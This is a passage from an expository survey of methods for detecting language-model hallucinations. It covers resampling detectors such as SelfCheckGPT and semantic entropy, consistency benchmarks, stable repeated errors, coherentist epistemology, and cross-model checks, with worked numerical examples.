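An early detector of this kind was SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes the answer that the user will see.
2. The model answers the same prompt several more times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
3. For each sentence of the first answer, a checker decides whether each extra sample supports it. Support scores 0 and lack of support scores 1.
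4. The average of these scores is the sentence's final score. The higher it is, the more suspect the sentence.

Suppose a sentence in the first answer gives 1968 as the year the lighthouse's last keeper left. Of four extra samples, one gives the same year, one gives 1975, one gives 1986 and one doesn't mention a keeper. Three of the four don't support the sentence, so it scores 0.75.

This is one of several versions, which differ in how they compare the texts. All of them can work from the text alone, so they suit commercial products whose internal workings outsiders cannot see. But the version above scores a sample that omits the keeper the same as one that contradicts the date, so a true detail that the model rarely mentions will look invented.

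### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focus on one kind of hallucination, confabulations, which they define as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model confabulates if it sometimes gives the correct answer, a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes names a different mutant, G12D, in reply to identical instructions.

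This definition resembles the "both" reading of hallucination, since a confabulation conflicts with the evidence and also varies between samples. But Farquhar and colleagues present confabulation as only one kind of hallucination, so their definition doesn't imply that a falsehood is acceptable when the model repeats it. They set aside consistent errors learned from bad training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, which they argue have different causes and need different remedies.

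The detector measures only whether answers are arbitrary. It samples ten answers to the question at temperature 1 and groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. For example, "It opened in 1871" and "The lighthouse's opening year was 1871" go in the same group. So does the bare answer "1871", because the entailment checker reads each answer together with the question.

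GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judged entailment in the main experiments. To save work, the software compares each new answer with only the first member of each group, and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison tests entailment in both directions. The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. A model's judgments may not follow that rule, so the grouping can depend on the order of the answers.

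The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If a proportion p of the answers falls in each group, the semantic entropy is

−Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all the groups. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0.

Now suppose four samples date the lighthouse to 1871, three to 1874, two to 1869 and one to 1880. The four groups contribute 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230 to the entropy, for a total of 1.28 nats. The table compares this split with other ways to divide ten answers.

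| How the ten answers divide | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

Grouping by meaning is the main improvement over earlier uses of entropy. If ten answers all gave 1871, each in different words, a program that compared the exact text would find ten groups and compute an entropy of 2.30 nats, while the semantic entropy would be 0.

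Farquhar and colleagues call this way of counting answers the discrete version. Their standard version also uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which penalizes long answers. At 0.9 per token, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35. The researchers therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives both answers a score of 0.9. They then add up the scores in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. They concede that averaging has little theoretical justification, but the discrete version, which does not use it, performed about as well.

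The formula doesn't depend on which group is right. According to the heritage register, the lighthouse opened in 1871, so a user who reads that date has the correct answer to a question with an entropy of 1.28. The entropy would be the same if the right date were 1880 or none of the four. Semantic entropy therefore scores the question more than any particular answer, which suits the uses Farquhar and colleagues suggest: declining to answer, warning the user and searching for better evidence.

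### How well it works

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school arithmetic). They used 400 test questions from each set and six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, for 30 combinations of model and question set. For each question, they graded a separate answer drawn at a temperature of 0.1 and checked whether the entropy of the ten samples predicted that that answer was wrong.

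The table shows the average AUROC of semantic entropy and three other detectors.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | The samples, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer, after it has seen the samples and some graded examples | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | The probabilities of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state and graded answers | 0.687 |

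Semantic entropy did clearly better than the alternatives, but it still ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. Its score was stable across the three model families, ranging from 0.78 to 0.81. However, all of these models are now obsolete, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be different today.

The experiment also favoured the kind of error the method can find. The researchers withheld the passages that come with some of the questions, because the models were too accurate to study when they had them. A model is more likely to guess without the passage. A business that uses a model to answer questions about supplied documents will see a different mix of errors.

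Farquhar and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the wrong answers in the test include consistent errors, which it cannot detect. They also infer that confabulations are a main category of error, since embedding regression did worse than their method even though it can in principle learn to detect every kind of error. The second inference is weak. Embedding regression was a basic classifier that used only the model's final internal state, so it may simply have been a poor detector.

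The method succeeded in one example from LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, the largest model tested, and failed in another. Asked about the function of a protein called STARD10, the model said in different answers that it regulated a growth pathway, the cell's skeleton, the production of egg and sperm cells, and the breakdown of fats. These answers fell into separate groups, so the method correctly flagged the question. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put the answers in different groups and raised a false alarm.

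A detector can also improve accuracy by selecting questions for the model to decline. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. If it declines the 20 with the highest entropy, and 15 of those would have been wrong, it loses five correct answers but gets 65 of the remaining 80 right, or 81%. Farquhar and colleagues averaged this accuracy over all possible cut-offs, and semantic entropy again did best.

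### Longer answers

Resampling works less well on a paragraph. If a model writes the second sentence of a biography twice, it may describe the person's family the first time and their profession the second. The sentences differ because the model chose a different topic, so the difference doesn't indicate whether it knows the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues solved this by turning claims into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online, then extracted 150 claims and labelled each true or false by hand. For each claim, a model wrote several questions that the claim might answer. For example, "The lighthouse opened in 1871" could become "When did the lighthouse open?" GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The software grouped these answers with the original claim, calculated the entropy and averaged it over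 the questions.

This avoids the problem of omissions in SelfCheckGPT, because every new answer has to address the point. It beat both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only when the system rejected more than 20% of the claims. The comparison was small, covering 150 claims about 21 people. The measure is also coarse. Four answers can divide in only five ways, so the entropy for any one question must be 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 or 1.39.

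### Making it cheaper

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Decoding Memories* that methods that ask again cost 5 to 10 times as much as a single answer. They noticed that much of this work is repetition. For example, a model asked for the capital of Brazil may begin several of its answers with "The capital of Brazil is". In tests with Llama2-7B-Chat, more than 70% of pairs of answers had the same opening, and these shared openings made up more than 25% of the words.

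A model always calculates the same next-token probabilities from the same preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore store the probabilities from earlier samples and reuse them until a new sample diverges. This saves time without changing the distribution of answers.

A second step does change it by lowering the temperature for tokens that seem to add little to the answer, such as "the". More samples then share the same wording, so the software can reuse more of its work. However, the software may misclassify a token that matters and suppress a real disagreement. Gao and colleagues report that the two steps together made sampling up to three times as fast on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and HaluEval, without reducing AUROC. At that speed, ten samples would still take about as long as three ordinary ones.

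The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a different way to reduce computation, called semantic entropy probes, from an Oxford team that included some of the original researchers. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activations, so once trained it needs only one answer. Training requires no answer key because software can calculate the target entropies. But using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

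### The same questions every day

A chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has a benchmark for this problem and published the first report from it, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. Staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

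Staff compared the responses by hand with answers they had prepared, and scored them on five criteria:

- *Factuality:* whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- *Transparency:* whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- *Timeliness:* whether the information is current.
- *Consistency:* whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and to different wordings.
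- *Civic responsibility:* whether the chatbot gives balanced information on democratic questions and avoids amplifying misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive civic ones. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The chatbots repeatedly gave outdated information and applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it.

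TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Staff asked them when England had last won a major football trophy. On some days several of them correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title, but on other days they answered 2022. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly asylum support payment as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

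Each of these wrong answers was once right, so a model may have learned both the old answer and the new one, and switch between them without inventing anything. These errors vary when the question is repeated, as guesses do, but a search for current information can fix them.

Another error was a miscalculation. On 4 August Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the result included that day's arrivals. Most of the other responses gave the right figure, but someone who asked only once would not have known this.

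Asking daily is a less controlled test than drawing ten samples at once. In the semantic entropy experiments, only the random seed changed. Over ten weeks, a company may update its model, a web search may return different pages, and the right answer may change, as it did when Burnham took office. A change of answer therefore doesn't show that the chatbot was guessing. But the daily test is closer to what users experience, and Full Fact could use the prepared answers to determine which response was wrong.

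The study is too small to rank chatbots. If staff asked all five chatbots every question on all 70 days, they collected about 7,700 responses, but these cover only 22 questions. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thinks the main problem is that chatbots use the same confident tone whether an answer is right or out of date.

### Right sixteen times out of sixteen

A much larger test came from Google on 24 November 2026. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably 18 models answer questions that most people find easy. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts. In one prompt, the model is shown some coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it is shown a neon sign and has to give the colour of the third letter of each word.

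The main score is the estimated chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 attempts in all. A model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times fails, although semantic entropy would rate it as perfectly safe. A model that is right only 15 times also fails. Of the four cells, only the one for answers that are both supported and stable earns credit.

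The five best models answered 96% to 98% of individual attempts correctly. Each succeeded at least once on every family, so all five scored 100% on the measure that requires only one success. But their scores for getting all 16 attempts right ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Small error rates add up over 16 attempts. If a model is right 99.5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that all 16 are right is 0.995^16, or about 92%. At 98% per attempt, the chance falls to 72%, and at 96% to 52%. The best models got all 16 right considerably more often than independence would predict, so their errors must cluster in particular families.

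For example, a model might always be right on 92% of families and be right 75% of the time on the rest. It would then be right on 98% of individual attempts and get all 16 attempts right in about 92% of families. Such a model is reliable on most simple questions and unreliable on a few, which is a different problem from a small risk of error on every question.

Many of those shaky questions involve images. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less on these tasks than on text and symbols. A score on this benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model answers simple, text-only factual questions.

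The scores also don't measure the failure rate on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. They chose these prompts in May and June 2026, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over the six months before its release.

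Whether errors cluster or spread out affects how well asking again can detect them. If a model is right three times in four, ten samples will include at least one wrong answer 94% of the time, and semantic entropy will usually flag the question. If it is right 99.5% of the time, ten samples will all be right about 95% of the time. The entropy will then be 0, even if the separate answer that the user sees is wrong. Comparing that answer with the samples, as SelfCheckGPT does, would expose the mistake, because all ten would contradict it.

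## Falsehoods the model repeats consistently

Asking again can't expose a stable error, because the samples agree just as they would on a fact the model has learned well. Anyone who trusts an answer because the samples agree is relying on an argument like this:

1. If a model's samples agree, the model gives that answer a high probability.
2. A model gives an answer a high probability only if its training text strongly supported it.
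3. Answers that the training text strongly supports are usually true.
4. So if a model's samples agree, the answer is usually true.

Agreement among samples is a good sign of high probability only if the temperature is not too low. Suppose a model gives one answer an 80% probability and another 20%, and the two differ in a single token. At temperature 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the more likely answer is about 4%. At temperature 0.5, that answer's probability rises to 94%, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to 40%.

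A model can also repeat an answer that its training text never supported. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked three times what sport Masahito Noto plays and answered "baseball" each time. He plays football. The model may have had almost no information about Noto and named a sport it associates with Japanese names, though the example can't confirm this.

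A claim can be false even when people repeat it often. Training data from the web, for example, will include many pages claiming that humans use only 10% of their brains.

The argument could still hold if these exceptions were rare enough. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 70% of them right. Its samples agree on 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Samples agree | Samples disagree | Total |
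|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Share right | 85% | 16% | 70% |

Agreement between samples raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to only about 85%, and a user who accepts every agreed answer will accept 120 falsehoods. Disagreement is much more informative because it lowers the chance to 16%. If the model makes those 120 errors every time, drawing more samples won't reveal them. Even if the samples agreed on all 700 right answers, 15% of the agreed answers would be wrong.

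### Coherent falsehoods

A model can repeat a set of false statements that fit together, just as it can repeat a single false date. Suppose a model always dates the opening of the Harrow Point lighthouse to 1874. It may add that the first keeper arrived that spring and that the town celebrated the centenary in 1974. These statements support one another, but they are all wrong if the lighthouse opened in 1871.

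Bertrand Russell made this point against the coherence theory of truth, which defines a true statement as one that fits a specified set of other statements. In the chapter *Truth and Falsehood* of *The Problems of Philosophy* (Standard Ebooks edition), he argues that more than one coherent body of beliefs is possible. An imaginative novelist could invent a past for the world that fits everything people know but differs from what happened. Russell holds that the belief that Charles I died in his bed is false because of a historical event, and that examining the belief itself could not reveal this.

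Defenders of the coherence theory have a reply that may save the theory but doesn't help the self-consistency test. *The Coherence Theory of Truth* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reply using another of Russell's objections, that the theory seems to make "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" true because it fits some set of statements. The defenders answer that only sets that people actually believe count, and nobody believes that one. The self-consistency test, however, compares a claim with whatever the model asserts, so if a model regularly asserted that Austen was hanged, the claim would pass.

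Russell still considered coherence an important test of truth once some truths are known. If an evaluator has confirmed from a register that the lighthouse opened in 1871, a story about its opening ceremony in 1874 is suspect because it conflicts with that date, however often the model repeats it. Agreement between samples can't replace the confirmed date in this test.

### Why samples are poor witnesses

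Fifteen samples that give the same answer might seem like fifteen witnesses who tell the same story. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that even unreliable witnesses can establish a story if they tell it independently, because false witnesses are unlikely to invent the same one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Olsson (2025) recounts the debate that followed.

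Suppose two people see a car leave an accident and each report the last three digits of its number plate. All 1,000 combinations are equally likely beforehand. Each witness gets the digits right 20% of the time and otherwise reports a wrong combination at random. A single report is probably wrong, but if both witnesses report 417, there is about a 98% chance that 417 is right, because two mistaken witnesses would hardly ever choose the same number.

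Lewis thought each witness needed at least a little credibility for this to work. In 1985 Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing that independent agreement could be enough even if a single report carried no weight. Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given the usual way of expressing the dispute in probabilities. Let A be the reported event, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two reports. The proof uses two assumptions:

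- *A single report carries no weight:* P(A | E₁) = P(A), and likewise for E₂. Each witness is then as likely to make the report when A is false as when A is true.
- *The reports are independent:* once someone knows whether A happened, learning of one report doesn't change the probability of the other.

Under these assumptions, the pair of reports is also equally likely whether or not A happened, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). If both witnesses choose at random from all 1,000 combinations and agree on 417, the chance that 417 is right remains 1 in 1,000. Some philosophers reject one of the assumptions or the use of probability. Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the proof, now thinks it uses the wrong definitions of independence and of having no weight.

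A model's answers are usually some evidence of the truth, but resampling also assumes that the samples are independent given the facts, meaning that someone who knows the facts can't use one sample to predict the next. This assumption can fail even though the software draws each sample separately and no sample influences another. A person who knows that the lighthouse opened in 1871, and then gets a sample that dates it to 1874, has reason to expect 1874 again, because the sample is evidence of which answer the model tends to give.

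Fifteen samples are therefore more like one witness repeating the same testimony fifteen times. They show how strongly the model favours an answer, and a thousand samples would show it more precisely. How far that preference is evidence that the answer is true depends on how reliable the model is on questions of that kind, which resampling cannot measure.

### Stable errors as models grow

Tan and colleagues counted stable errors in nine open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They applied their strict 15-sample standard, drawing the samples at temperature 0.5. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but about as many stable errors or slightly more.

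If this trend continues, asking again will catch a shrinking share of errors. In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose a larger model makes 60 unstable errors instead of 180 but still makes 120 stable ones. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, but disagreement between its answers reveals only a third of its errors, compared with 60% for the smaller model.

Although the total is constant, a larger model could correct some of the smaller models' errors while settling on one wrong answer to questions that the smaller models answer inconsistently. Tan and colleagues suggest that stable errors might come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases that later training introduces, but they tested neither idea. The models they studied date from 2024, so current ones may not follow the trend.

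They also tested whether detectors can find stable errors. For each model they made one test set with only stable errors and another with only unstable ones, and kept the numbers of right and wrong answers the same. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
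| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier using the model's internal state, trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Classifier using the model's internal state, trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy's failure to detect stable errors follows almost directly from the definition. If every stable error has an entropy of zero, it can at best tie with a right answer, and it ranks below any right answer that varies. Ties count as half, so if 92% of the right answers also had an entropy of zero, the expected AUROC would be 0.46. Across four models and both question sets, the AUROC for stable errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

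None of the other detectors compares samples, but all of them also did worse on stable errors, so a stable error must resemble a right answer in ways other than being repeated. The classifiers kept the most accuracy, but they need graded answers for training and access to the model's internal state.

### Rewording the question

Ganesh and colleagues varied how each question was presented, whereas drawing more samples changes only the random seed. They say a benchmark shows *prompt multiplicity* if changing the presentation changes a model's answer to at least one question. The term comes from research on "predictive multiplicity", in which models with similar overall accuracy disagree about individual cases.

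A single changed answer meets that definition, so they also measure *ambiguity*, the share of benchmark questions for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers.

If a model chooses option A for nine versions of a question and option B for the tenth, the question counts as ambiguous. But the chance that two random versions give the same answer is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, which is above the 80% that Ganesh and colleagues require for a stable answer. A high ambiguity score therefore doesn't mean that the model is guessing on every question counted as ambiguous.

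The table gives their results for six models on two benchmarks. Med-HALT contains medical questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to expose misconceptions and myths common on the web.

| Model | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 29% | 52% | 20% | 23% |
| Pythia-12B | 28% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 29% | 56% | 23% | 18% |
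| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35% | 61% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 35% | 31% | 39% | 17% |
| OPT-30B | 28% | 50% | 23% | 23% |

On Med-HALT, five of the six models changed their answers to at least half the questions when the options were reordered. Yet the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across versions was less than one percentage point. A model can lose some right answers and gain about as many others, so its overall score can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers change.

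The two Llama models in the table have the same accuracy on Med-HALT but very different ambiguity. One question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, has a fever and joint pain, and is being tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although it has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was available. Llama3-8B, which lacks the extra training to follow instructions, made the same error at first but changed its answer when the order of the options changed. A doctor who repeated the question would have reason to distrust Llama3-8B but might be reassured by Llama3-8B-Instruct's unchanging answer.

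Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable. Ganesh and colleagues think this probably reflects the benchmark's design, which is plausible, because a model that has learned a popular myth should repeat it however the question is worded. But the researchers reordered the answer options on Med-HALT and the worked examples before the question on TruthfulQA, and reordering the options may disturb a model more. The models are also old, and multiple-choice tests differ from ordinary use.

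Ganesh and colleagues then tested four detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, and concluded that the detectors detect inconsistency rather than error. For each of 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores over the right answers and over the wrong ones, and checked whether the two averages differed significantly. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. Four detectors and three benchmarks gave 12 tests of each kind. The scores distinguished stable from unstable answers in 11 tests, but right from wrong answers in only 6.

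The detectors succeeded in six of 12 tests, too many to support the conclusion as stated. They distinguished right from wrong answers in three of four tests on Med-HALT, three of four on the third benchmark (Wiki-FACTOR) and none on TruthfulQA. This suggests a narrower conclusion, that these detectors can find errors where errors tend to vary but fail where they tend to be stable. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that significance tests on averages don't show how well a detector would sort individual answers.

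Giving the models retrieved passages increased the number of stable right answers. It also turned many stable errors into answers that changed with the wording, because the search software matched words and so found different passages for different paraphrases. Ganesh and colleagues treat this as a new source of inconsistency, but it partly helps with error detection, since a user who rewords the question might now notice the problem.

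### Looking for other signs

Darshan and colleagues measured how much harder repeated errors are to detect. They drew three samples per question from four models, using factual questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA. They counted a question as a hallucination if none of its three samples contained the right answer, and as a repeated error if at least two of those samples gave matching wrong answers. This requirement is much weaker than Tan and colleagues', which used 15 samples.

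A detector that measured disagreement between the three answers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated ones. Darshan and colleagues warn that this comparison is circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore kept the same groups but measured how much the full responses differed in vocabulary or meaning. The gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 for vocabulary and between 0.08 and 0.26 for meaning, but repeated errors remained harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

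Those measures still compare samples, which doesn't completely remove the circularity, so a stricter test used only one sample at a time. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its words over many steps. A classifier learned to predict errors from when the model fixed each word and how confident it was at that point. The gap for LLaDA was about 0.1 on each question set. Dream's gaps were in the same direction, but only one of the three was statistically significant. The classifier's AUROC on repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79, so these errors are partly detectable from a single sample.

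Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for signs of these falsehoods in how training would adjust the model. They use the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each of the model's parameters would raise or lower the probability of an answer. They suggest that when the question changes slightly, the gradient should barely change for a fact the model learned from many varied texts, but should change more for an error it memorized from a few.

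Their method finds the main name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan", and calculates the gradient g for that name in the model's last block of layers. It then adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and calculates the gradient again, as g′. The score is

‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and cos(g, g′) is 1 if both gradients point in the same direction. With a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.9, the score is 0.2. With a length of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.98, it is 0.01, which is less suspect.

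To test this on stable errors, Liew and colleagues drew five samples per question from two Llama models and kept only the questions with highly consistent answers. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 over six combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. It did best in all six, but sometimes narrowly. On real Google questions with Llama 3, it scored 0.766, compared with 0.761 for a simpler version of semantic entropy. That version should score 0.5 if all the samples for every question agree, so the test probably included some questions whose answers varied.

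The theory behind the method is also weak. Its main theorem assumes that g is zero, which would make the score zero for every answer. The experiments are better evidence. In one direct calculation, the region around stable errors was 2.5 times as sharply curved as the region around facts.

Even if the hypothesis about curvature is correct, the method separates well-supported answers from poorly supported ones, whether or not they are true. Liew and colleagues concede that it may flag rare facts, because a model may have memorized them from only a few texts. By the same reasoning, it should treat a popular myth like a well-established fact. The researchers did not test it on TruthfulQA, where this weakness would be most likely to appear. The method also requires access to the model's gradients.

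### Asking a second model

A second model may provide a more independent check. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error.

The 1,000 answers from earlier show how useful a low overlap in errors could be. Of the 785 agreed answers, 665 were right and 120 were wrong. Suppose a second model gives the same answer in 85% of the right cases and 10% of the wrong ones. If the user accepts only answers that both models give, 577 remain, of which 12 (2%) are false. The user also loses 100 right answers. If the second model instead repeated 60% of the errors, 72 of the 637 accepted answers (11%) would be false.

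The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, and Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large as Qwen2.5 14B. Llama could probably answer many of the questions correctly, so the low overlap is partly due to the difference in ability. Two equally capable models might share more of their errors.

Tan and colleagues propose giving a second model the question and the first model's answer, without asking it for its own answer, and training a classifier to judge the first model's answer from the second model's internal state. The final score is a weighted average of this classifier's score and the score of a similar classifier for the first model. On stable errors, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 with the first model alone and from 0.81 to 0.93 with both.

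Most of the benefit from a large second model seems to come from its greater knowledge. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions, a classifier for that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825 on stable errors. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.879, but the Llama classifier alone scored 0.874. With Qwen2.5 72B, a larger model from the same family, the best weighting gave the first model zero weight. Small models from either family also helped, but they raised the AUROC by no more than about 0.02.

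Darshan and colleagues also compared LLaDA and Dream on 347 questions that both models got wrong. Both models repeated their errors on 67 of these questions. LLaDA repeated its error on 181 questions where Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on 17. The researchers conclude that whether an error repeats depends on both the model and the question.

LLaDA repeated an error on 80% of the 84 questions where Dream did, compared with 71% of all 347 questions, so a repeated error from Dream is only weak evidence that LLaDA will repeat one on the same question. These counts don't show how often the two models gave the same wrong answer, which is what matters to a user who compares their answers.

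Models from different companies can still learn the same falsehood from the same source. Microsoft's and Google's chatbots both described the invented eye condition bixonimania as real, so a user who checked one against the other would have found agreement. Popular misconceptions are likely to cause the same problem on a larger scale, since developers train on much of the same public web. The overlap figures from Tan and colleagues and from Darshan and colleagues don't measure this risk well, because they come from trivia, science and other factual questions that weren't chosen for having popular wrong answers. TruthfulQA would be a better test. Ganesh and colleagues found that models from several families make mostly stable errors on it, but this doesn't show that the models choose the same wrong options as each other.

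Models' answers can also become less independent when the models read one another's answers. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents discuss 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA over five rounds, with each agent reading its neighbours' previous answers. He measured the spread of false claims with a reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics. Above 1, false claims keep spreading from agent to agent, and below 1 they die out. The number was 1.08 without any defence and 1.21 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections.

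Jamshidi's defence gives unreliable agents less influence, isolates some of them and checks claims against outside evidence. It lowered the reproduction number to 0.81 and the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2%. Because the defence includes an evidence check, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from limiting the agents' influence on one another. Someone who wants a second opinion can avoid this kind of spread more simply by getting the second model's answer before showing it the first model's answer.

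## What "confident" means and how it is scored

Under the definition, a claim can be a hallucination only if the model asserts it confidently. Researchers use "confident" in at least four senses:

- *Assertive wording:* the answer contains no hedge such as "probably" or "I think".
- *Token probability:* the model gave the tokens of the answer a high probability.
- *Stated confidence:* the model says how sure it is, for example "I'm 90% certain".
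- *Agreement among samples:* the model gives the same answer when someone asks again.

The definition relies on assertive wording, because that is what a reader sees. Detectors mostly rely on token probability or agreement among samples.

Suppose a user asks a model when the Harrow Point lighthouse opened, and it replies, "It opened in 1871." The wording is confident, but the model may have given "1871" a probability of only 40%, and only four in ten sampled answers may agree with it. If the user then asks how sure it is, the model may say "95%". That figure is also generated text, so it need not match the 40%.

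### Evidence that the senses come apart

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of a model whose answers were worded assertively but disagreed with each other. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January without hedging, though his birthday is in autumn.

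Token probability and agreement among samples can also differ. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) report an answer from Google's Gemma model whose first token had a probability of only 0.31, although the semantic entropy was zero, meaning that all the sampled answers meant the same thing. This can happen because a model can start the same answer in several ways, such as "1871" or "In 1871", and each first token may have a low probability. Simhi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found stated confidence often unreliable.

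In their main experiment, they looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it has the right answer available. They first selected trivia questions and real Google queries that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once at temperature zero and five times at 0.5. They then put text before each question. In one version, a user who sounds like a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob takes a test on which he needs only half marks. When the model then answered wrongly, they measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, by the difference between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy.

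The cut-off for each measure was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side of the cut-off. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a probability of 0.98 to its answer that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen gas. The right answer is hydrogen chloride, which the model had given when the question came without the extra text.

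Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make it more confident in its wrong answers. About 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9.

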